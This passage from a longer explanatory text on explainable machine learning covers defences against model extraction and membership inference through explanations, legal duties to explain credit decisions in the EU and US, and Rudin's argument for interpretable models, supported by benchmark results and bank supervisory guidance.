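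Many explanation methods have settings that can limit what they disclose, and DeepLeak tunes these. LIME and SHAP, for example, divide a picture into segments, and using fewer segments generally reveals less about whether the picture was in the training data. DeepLeak tries about 20 combinations of settings and attacks the explanations each time to find the best balance between leakage and usefulness.

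Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 methods on three image datasets. They report that DeepLeak reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent while lowering utility by at most 3.3 per cent on average. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, as the share of members an attacker identified from explanations alone at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Explanation method | No defence | Private training (ε = 8) | DeepLeak |
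|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% | 0.19% | 0.84% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.90% | 13.84% | 0.00% |
| Anchors (conditions that fix the prediction) | 45.44% | 41.79% | 14.16% |

Private training did little to prevent leaks from ProtoDash and Anchors. ProtoDash explains a prediction by picking examples from a dataset, so protecting the model alone can't be expected to protect those examples. DeepLeak did better on both methods, though an attacker could still identify one in seven training-set members from Anchors.

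The utility figure is limited evidence of usefulness because it measures only stability. An explanation scores well if it barely changes when the input changes slightly, so a blank explanation would score perfectly and leak nothing. On saliency maps for pictures of traffic signs, masking alone more than doubled the sensitivity to small changes, while clipping, masking and then adding noise cut it by 89 per cent. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that the added noise obscures the effect of small changes. They did not test whether people could still learn anything from the altered explanations.

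The leakage figures depend on an unusual attack. When the researchers trained the attack in the standard way, it identified at most 0.52 per cent of members for any of the seven explanation methods. It became much stronger when they trained it on non-members from a different distribution, so it may partly have learned to distinguish two kinds of picture. The attacker in the main tests also had some of the model's real training images. Without them, the rate for SmoothGrad fell from 10.38 to 5.72 per cent, although the rate for some other methods rose. DeepLeak offers no formal guarantee, and a different attack might find leakage that this one missed.

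### Defences that attackers can get round

Small changes to explanations do little to prevent copying. Oksuz and colleagues report a test of this defence against DMEAE, the attack that penalises a copy when its explanations differ from the original's. Perturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. A copy learns from patterns across many explanations, so an error in each one may matter little.

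An attacker can also average noise away. If the lender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reply, the average of 100 replies about the same applicant is typically off by only 0.05. The lender can prevent this by always returning the same noisy explanation for the same record, but the attacker can get around that by varying the record slightly.

Withholding part of an explanation fails if the attacker can supply the missing part, as Magara and colleagues showed for the edges of LIME's default bins. The result was broadly the same when LIME instead placed the edges using small decision trees fitted to the model's predictions. These edges should be harder to imitate because they depend on the model, but the attacker could fit similar trees to the model's predictions for a few starting records.

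Protecting only a model's predictions still lets attackers exploit its explanations. A defence called MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores to disrupt membership inference attacks. According to Oksuz and colleagues, attacks that also used explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it. A service that releases both predictions and explanations therefore has to test them together.

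### Less precise advice for applicants

A service can also make its counterfactual explanations less exact. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, who built differential privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals. This lowered the fidelity of copies of the model towards the level reached without any counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their value as advice.

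Adding noise also disadvantages applicants. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both figures in the nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (1, 2). Half the time, the result falls short of the boundary, and the lender would turn down an applicant who followed it. For the advice to work 95 per cent of the time, the lender has to aim 0.33 beyond the boundary, which increases the distance the applicant must move from 1.39 to 1.72.

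Rounding avoids that risk because the lender can always round in the safe direction. With an income of 1, the applicant needs a debt of 0.33 or less. If the lender rounds down to a multiple of 0.25, it advises a debt of 0.25, which is sure to work and only slightly harder to achieve. An attacker could still find a point on the boundary by raising the income until the advice changes to 0.5, which happens at an income of 1.25. That search takes about as many queries as one that uses decisions alone, so for this formula the rounded advice gives an attacker little extra help. A lender with a more complex model would have to test whether this still holds.

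In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose giving true but narrow explanations for models made of rules. Suppose a model declines everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender tells a 20-year-old that it declines people aged 20 or under with incomes below $5,000. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the model also declines older people with the same income. The method, Faithful Defense, adds conditions so that each explanation covers as few people as possible, and it reuses an earlier explanation whenever one fits.

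Zhong and colleagues tested it on three credit datasets, allowing the attacker 2,000 queries and explaining only refusals. On two of them, the attacker's copies of the model usually made more mistakes than copies made when the service disclosed the rule it had applied, and were sometimes about as inaccurate as copies made without any explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third. LIME explanations written as similar rules were often false. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the people the model would have approved fitted a stated reason for refusal.

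The narrow explanation can still mislead. The 20-year-old might decide to wait a year and apply again, although only the income matters. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the applicant would still not know that one of the stated conditions is irrelevant.

### Query limits and stored reports

A query limit works best against attacks that need many queries. It could stop MEGEX, which used millions of queries to copy an image classifier, but not an attacker who needs only one exact counterfactual to copy a linear model. Some services also look for suspicious patterns. PRADA, for example, flags sets of queries with an unusual distribution. Aïvodji and colleagues warned that an attack with few queries can resemble ordinary use, and that an attacker can spread queries over several identities. With a limit of five explanations per account,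 an attacker would need 200 accounts to make 1,000 queries. An attacker could easily open that many if each required only an email address, but would find it hard if every query had to be a loan application from a verified person.

Strict limits on queries also hinder honest investigators. In the bouncer problem, for example, a user may need more than a hundred pairs of profiles to expose discrimination. A lender could allow approved auditors more queries, but the lender would then choose who audits it.

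Query limits don't protect a report once it has left the service. The lender has to treat the report as personal data by restricting who can open it, encrypting it, recording each access and deleting it when it is no longer needed. Staff and applicants also don't need the same report. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, notes that feature attributions are useful to researchers but hard for ordinary users to understand. Applicants therefore lose little if the lender gives them the main reasons in words and keeps exact Shapley values for its analysts.

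### Attacking the explanations before release

The second of the 2019 guidelines is that practitioners should learn how others misuse explanations. A company can apply that knowledge in a security audit by attacking its own service with and without explanations before releasing them.

A lender worried that someone will copy its model might assume an attacker has 100 realistic records and can make 1,000 queries. Its security team builds one copy from decisions alone and another from decisions and explanations, keeping the records, query limit and type of copy the same. If the copies agree with the model on 90 and 96 per cent of new applicants, the explanations add six percentage points of fidelity. The team should also record how fidelity grows with each query, because both copies might eventually reach 96 per cent, the one built with explanations after 200 queries and the other after 5,000.

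The version without explanations should use the best attack available, not just the same attack with the explanations removed. Otherwise the audit may attribute to explanations a gain that a better search would also provide, as happened with LIME's bin edges. DeepLeak's leakage score has a related limitation because its attack uses only explanations. If the lender's predictions already identify the same members, withholding the explanations doesn't protect them.

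The team needs many records to test for membership inference. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means one false alarm, so the result could depend on a single person. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend reporting how results differ between records. When the company adds a defence, the team should repeat the audit with an attacker who knows about the defence, and list the attacks that still work.

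### What the law requires companies to explain

A lender that found its explanations leaked a lot of information might prefer to stop giving them. European law has allowed this less readily since a case about an Austrian phone contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, gave only a limited explanation and claimed trade secrecy. Inventa, an intellectual property firm, notes that Austrian law generally restricted access to information in such cases.

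In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, which a complex formula would not do. The law firm CMS summarizes the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025).

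Trade secrets can still limit what a company must disclose, but the company can't refuse disclosure just by invoking them. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* describes this as a review behind closed doors.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the rules in the Austrian case concern fully automated ones. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

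It is debatable when lenders must start complying with Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment kept the general start date and postponed only certain duties and types of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. A customer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems. A lender could reply that its system won't legally count as high-risk until December 2027. The Austrian ruling is unaffected by this question because it rests on data protection law, although White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that separate proposals to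 change that law were still under negotiation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The regulation that implements it requires these to be the principal reasons, and lenders can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons. Zhong and colleagues quote the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not diminish applicants' right to specific reasons. The statute requires those reasons whether or not the bureau's guidance remains in force.

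### Whether attackers need what the law requires

A short list of reasons reveals very little to someone trying to copy the model. The applicant at (1, 2) might learn that the debt was too high and the income too low, without seeing any figures. Magara and colleagues found that feature rankings gave no systematic advantage in copying models of tabular data, though they did not test neural networks. A list of reasons probably wouldn't give one either.

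The order of the reasons can still reveal something about a simple model. For an applicant with an income of −1, the lender's formula subtracts 2 points for income and 3 for each unit of debt. Debt therefore becomes the first reason once it exceeds 0.67, and an attacker who found that threshold would know the ratio of the two weights. Finding it would take a series of applications. Without the reasons, the attacker could work out the same ratio from the decisions alone, using about two such series.

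European law may require an explanation that is more useful to an attacker. The Court suggested that a company could meet its duty by telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can reveal a linear model in one query. However, the Court did not ask for the nearest possible point or for several alternatives, and only people about whom the company has made a decision have this right, not everyone who sends a query. The lender could say that a debt of 0.25 or less would have been enough. The applicant could act on that or dispute it, but it would not be precise enough for a thief to copy the model from one query.

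Zhong and colleagues take a stricter view of the law, arguing that a legally sufficient explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that it reveals the reasoning the model used. If courts agreed, explaining decisions would conflict much more sharply with limiting disclosure, because a complete rule discloses how the model treats everyone who fits it. Their own remedy might then face legal difficulty in the United States, since an irrelevant condition about age is hard to describe as a principal reason for refusing credit.

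Less detailed explanations also make deception easier. Masking small attributions could hide a small contribution from a prohibited feature, and a lender caught giving a false reason could blame the noise. The review behind closed doors partly addresses this, because an authority can demand details that the lender withholds from applicants and model thieves. But under the Austrian ruling, that review begins with a dispute over one person's explanation, and to find discrimination, an authority would need the lender's decisions about many people.

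## Using interpretable models for critical decisions

A lender that published a readable model would not have to limit its explanations, because anyone could work out a decision from the model itself. In their fourth guideline, Hall and colleagues recommend highly interpretable models for life-altering or high-value decisions, and for any system whose mistakes people should be able to appeal. They recommend this because they are wary of black boxes, models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret. Black boxes are hard to explain and sometimes behave in surprising ways, attackers can exploit them, and they often reproduce social bias in the data.

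Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that organisations making high-stakes decisions should replace black boxes with interpretable models instead of explaining them. Rudin had worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding one that needed a complete black box.

### Why Rudin would replace black boxes

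Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, an organisation could discard the original and use the explanation instead. An imperfect imitation must be wrong for some inputs. At 90 per cent fidelity, it is wrong about one person in ten, and that person can't tell from the explanation that it is wrong.

This reasoning applies to surrogate models but not to direct explanations. The gradient of the loan formula, (2, −3), for example, contains no error. Rudin objects that many explanations of this kind leave out too much. In one example, the saliency map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a transverse flute. The maps show which pixels the network relies on but not what it does with them.

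Black-box models are also harder to use in practice. The criminal risk score COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, but a judge who can't see the formula may not know to do so. COMPAS also requires more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 answers (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of those with three answers.

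An organisation might accept these drawbacks in return for much better predictions. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income and debt.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical support for this claim comes from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F whose loss L, a measure of error on the training data, is close to the lowest achievable:

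R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here f* is the best model in the class and ε is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a geometric version of the argument, in which each model is a point and similar models are close together. If the Rashomon set can hold four separate balls of a certain size, and every ball of that size contains at least one simple model, then the set contains at least four simple models. The argument depends on the second condition, that simple models can closely approximate complex ones.

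The same paper attributes the effect to noise in the world. Suppose chance events, such as illness, make even the best model wrong on 20 per cent of borrowers, and a simple rule disagrees with that model on five borrowers in every 100. If the noise is evenly spread, the best model is right on about four of those five and the rule on about one, so the rule makes about three more mistakes per 100 borrowers. If the best model were wrong 40 per cent of the time, the same disagreement would lead to only about one more mistake. Simple models are therefore more likely to compete with complex ones in predicting crime or default than in tasks with little noise, such as reading clear printed digits.

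The theory implies that a good simple model is likely to exist, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset or show how to find it. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, treats the Rashomon effect as a central challenge, because models with the same test accuracy may process the data in substantially different ways. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that they can also differ in fairness and in their predictions for individuals. An applicant rejected by one model might have been approved by another that is just as accurate. A lender can use this freedom to choose a fairer or more readable model, but it needs a reason other than test accuracy for its choice.

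### How to build and read an interpretable model

**Rule lists.** CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

This resembles the objective of LaundryML, the fairwashing algorithm, but CORELS measures errors about real outcomes and has no unfairness term. With λ at 0.01, a rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without examining them, and needed less than a minute to find the best list for the Florida defendants:

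1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. The list predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with two earlier offences, but would not if she were 24.

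**Scoring systems.** A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. RiskSLIM, another algorithm from Rudin's group, chooses points between −10 and 10 for each feature by minimising the usual loss for logistic regression plus a penalty for every feature with a non-zero score. Simply rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give less accurate scores. In one RiskSLIM model, four items add a point each, among them having at least two earlier arrests and being 18 to 24 at release, while being 40 or older at release subtracts a point. The model converts the total into a risk of arrest within three years:

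risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Someone who meets only these two conditions scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with two earlier arrests scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9 per cent.

**Explainable boosting machines.** An explainable boosting machine (EBM) allows each feature a curve of any shape and adds the curves up. For the lender it might take the form

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₁₂(income, debt)

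Training fits a tiny tree to the current errors using income alone, adds a small fraction of its output to the model, does the same for debt, and repeats the cycle many times. The income trees together form the curve f₁. The last term covers an interaction, which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid. To check a decision, the reader adds up the heights of the curves at the applicant's figures. A model with 50 features has at least 50 curves, so it takes much longer to read than a rule list.

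**Monotonic boosted trees.** A monotonic boosted model adds up hundreds of trees, but the training program rejects any split that would move the prediction in a forbidden direction. A reader can't trace a decision by hand, but knows which way each constrained feature moves the prediction. Hall and colleagues recommend constraints partly because an unconstrained model may treat two similar people differently over a small difference in their data, which a comparison of group averages would miss. A monotonic constraint only partly prevents this, because it still allows large jumps in the permitted direction. Rudin places lightly constrained models like these on a spectrum that extends to models in which a person can see how all the variables work together.

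### Adding explanations to a readable model

Rudin wants interpretable models to make post-hoc explanations unnecessary, while Hall and colleagues recommend using the two together. Their example is the decision tree for credit card default, which they read alongside Shapley values. The tree's AUC on validation data was 0.74, meaning it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer 74 per cent of the time. They report no AUC for their unconstrained boosted model, so the example doesn't show whether the tree is less accurate, or by how much.

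The tree shows the path that led to a customer's prediction, and the Shapley values rank the features by contribution. Hall and colleagues think this ranking would help lenders write consistent refusal notices. But it can include features the tree never checked for that customer, so a lender that wants to state the actual reasons should take them from the path.

Rudin describes a type of model that directly provides the reasons for its decisions. It rejects a loan application if any one of several conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades", or a short credit history combined with at least one bad trade. Any condition that applies is a complete reason for the rejection, so an applicant needs to see only one, even if the model contains hundreds.

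*No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, argues that these models need explaining too, and that nobody has a rigorous definition of "interpretable". A path through a decision tree, for example, can include conditions that did not affect the decision. If a tree first tests whether income is above average and then, on both branches, refuses anyone whose debt is above 0.5, the path for a rejected applicant includes income even though it made no difference. An analyst can find the redundant condition by checking the other branch, but only because the tree is readable.

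Hall and colleagues also describe SAFE ML, a method that uses a complex model to improve a simple one. If a boosted model shows that default risk jumps when a payment is two months late, the analyst can add "two months late" as a yes-or-no feature to a scoring system. The complex model helps design the scoring system but isn't used to make decisions about customers. Rudin likewise accepts using black boxes to find out what accuracy is achievable.

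### Appealing against a decision

Hall and colleagues ask how someone mistakenly refused a loan or parole could appeal without knowing how the model reached its decision. They cite a *New York Times* article about Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York who faced this problem in 2016. Rudin cites the same article as evidence that typing errors in COMPAS questionnaires sometimes decide outcomes.

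A published scoring system would let a prisoner show that an error mattered. In the RiskSLIM model, one of the four items that add a point is an earlier arrest under a local ordinance. If the file of a 30-year-old with two other arrests wrongly lists such an arrest, the score rises from 1 to 2 and the risk from 50 to 73.1 per cent. With a secret scoring system, the prisoner might prove the entry false but be unable to show that it affected the result.

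Fixing errors in the data doesn't strictly require a readable model, because the authorities could recalculate a secret score with the corrected answer. But the prisoner does need a readable model to argue that an answer should count for less, because that requires knowing how much it counts. People can still miss mistakes in a readable model, as the apartment-pricing experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed.

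### Accuracy in justice, health and credit

Rudin reports that the three-rule CORELS list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Florida data, but gives no percentages. The result is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, across several definitions and types of crime.

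Rudin points to a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin was on the winning team, and the result covers only one dataset.

Medical researchers disagree about how far such results extend. Rudin cites reports of logistic regression matching deep neural networks on medical records. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* also calls the superiority of black boxes a myth. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on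 average, even if it is opaque. If an opaque test missed eight of every 100 cancers and an interpretable one missed ten, insisting on the interpretable test would harm two more of every 100 patients with cancer.

That calculation assumes the opaque test performs as well in a new hospital as it did in the study. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, whose network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem, and so concedes that post-hoc explanations are useful for finding faults.

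Some medical models must be short enough for clinicians to apply in real time. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, a study of children with blunt torso injuries, therefore considered only rule-based models with fewer than ten steps.

### Accuracy on general benchmarks

Examples from individual fields may favour the side that chose them, so a broad benchmark is a better test. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They compared 16 types of model, including EBMs and linear models. Rudin had warned that researchers often tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly, which creates an illusion of progress. Erickson and colleagues reduced this risk for the EBM by using settings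 its developers supplied.

They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the expected share of contests that model A wins against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

In the table, improvability is how much a model's error would fall, on average, if the analyst switched to the best model for each dataset. The win shares are derived from the ratings. The results are for models after tuning and combining several versions of each.

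| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against LightGBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 55% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | – | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 20% | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 3% | 30.6% |

On this evidence, interpretable models are usually less accurate, though Elo exaggerates the difference because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.80, reducing its shortfall from a perfect 1.0 by 14.4 per cent would raise the AUC to about 0.83. A parole board with a few hundred cases a year might never notice that difference, though it might matter to a lender with a million customers. Combining several EBMs also makes the result harder to read. A tuned EBM that wasn't combined with others had a rating of 1236, against 1450 for LightGBM.

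The gap has probably widened since. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. They take a new table's training rows as input and make predictions without further training. In Prior Labs' own results on the TabArena datasets, published in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the standard model has a rating of 1866 and tuned and combined LightGBM has 1404, which implies that TabPFN-3.5 would beat LightGBM in about 93 per cent of contests. The report's tables include neither EBMs nor linear models. Ratings also depend on which models are compared, so subtracting the EBM's 2025 rating from TabPFN-3.5's would not measure the gap.

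TabPFN-3.5 is also much harder to interpret than boosted trees because it has 220 million parameters. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which describes itself as the first analysis of how TabPFN models work internally, found some interpretable structure but says that researchers still understand very little about how the models compute a prediction.

These results don't transfer directly to lending, because TabArena splits its data at random, whereas a lender trains on past customers and predicts future ones. Prior Labs also used a second benchmark, in which some datasets are split by time. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but tuned conventional neural networks beat it on the time-split datasets, although the two were about level on those with up to 100,000 rows. Some gaps are also too small to matter. For example, the leading models all had AUCs above 0.997 on a dataset of Polish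 company bankruptcies.

Tests on fixed datasets also can't assess Rudin's best practical argument, that interpretable models help a team improve its data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and rebuilding the features. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones. A team could do some of this with a black box and direct explanations, as Hall and colleagues did when they used residuals and Shapley values to find faults in their credit model.

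The evidence therefore doesn't show whether interpretable models are generally less accurate than black-box models. To find out for its own task, an organisation has to make a serious attempt at building an interpretable model and compare its accuracy with that of a black-box model.

### Images and language

A short rule list can't classify photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's alternative is a network that explains its answer by comparing the photograph with examples. During training, its last layer selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The answer is computed from those similarities, whereas a saliency map is computed after the answer.

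Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, though harder to train. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, so only the model's last step is interpretable. A reader can see that the model matched two throats, but not whether it compared colour, texture or lighting.

Large language models have no comparable interpretable substitute. Publishing a model's reasoning trace doesn't make it interpretable, because the trace may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. An organisation can still use a language model without letting it make the decision. For example, a lender might use one to extract an applicant's income and debts from bank statements, let the applicant correct the figures, and then apply a published scoring system.

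### Publishing a model and keeping it secret

Publishing an interpretable model removes several dangers of explanations. Nobody needs to steal a model that is already public, and the owner can't add a branch that treats artificial records differently, as scaffolding does, without readers seeing it. A dishonest owner could publish one model and use another, but every applicant could check their decision against the published version, which is much easier than verifying a cryptographic proof. A single mismatch would be evidence of deception. A published model can still discriminate through a feature such as postcode, so it needs the same bias tests as any other.

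Simple models are the easiest secret models to steal. Three queries reveal the loan formula, and counterfactuals can reveal a decision tree exactly. An outsider who knew the five items in the RiskSLIM model and received the risk for each query could work out all the points from six replies. Rudin acknowledges that this gives companies a reason to make their secret models complicated. A lender that followed the fourth guideline but refused to publish its model would therefore make it easier to copy.

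A company that charges for each prediction can't easily keep doing so after publishing its model, because customers can then make the calculation themselves. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model. This could suit public services such as courts, but it would suit competing lenders less well, since each hopes to judge risk better than the others.

People may also game a published model. Rudin argues that this usually indicates bad design, since the steps that improve a credit score should also make a person more creditworthy. Rudin offers no field evidence for this, and whether it holds depends on the model's features. People can't change their age or erase an earlier offence to get a better prediction from the CORELS list, but a credit applicant can temporarily move a debt to a relative. A thief who could read a bank's fraud rules would keep each purchase just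 below the threshold. Fraud detection is a high-value use in which secrecy and a good track record probably serve customers better than publishing the model.

A published model may also reveal something about its training data, though a very simple one reveals little. If CORELS trains on 6,000 people with λ at 0.01, every rule it keeps must correct a net 60 mistakes, so it cannot keep a rule just to fit one person. One record could still change which of two rule lists it chooses, so this is not a formal guarantee like differential privacy. More flexible models carry more risk. A narrow spike in an EBM's curve may come from a few customers, and a prototype network displays pieces of real training images, which could be patients' scans.

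### What American bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors don't require interpretable models. Hall and colleagues' guidelines listed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, among the rules that might call for interpretable models and explanations. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

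The new guidance leaves the choice of model to the bank. It states that more complex models carry more inherent risk, and that complex models and those most important to the business should be tested more rigorously. A bank can check whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the guidance suggests using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or method, but the guidance still treats understanding the model as good practice.

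The guidance is also weaker than a rule. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Lending laws still apply, so a bank that chooses a black-box model has to find accurate reasons for each refusal.

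Rudin proposed two stricter rules. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A regulator would find this hard to enforce, because the company has little reason to look for such a model and the two could disagree about what counts as equally accurate. The second would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank that tests its black box against a scoring system or an EBM under the 2026 guidance already produces that figure, but the guidance does not require it to run the test or publish the result.

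In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that policymakers should distinguish between models that are interpretable by design and black boxes with explanations added afterwards, especially in high-risk uses. All three work for PolyML, which develops its own technique for building explainable models, so they would benefit if regulators favoured models that are interpretable by design. Even so, the distinction matters for enforcement, because an examiner can recalculate a decision from a scoring system but can at most check that a post-hoc explanation is consistent with a black box's behaviour.
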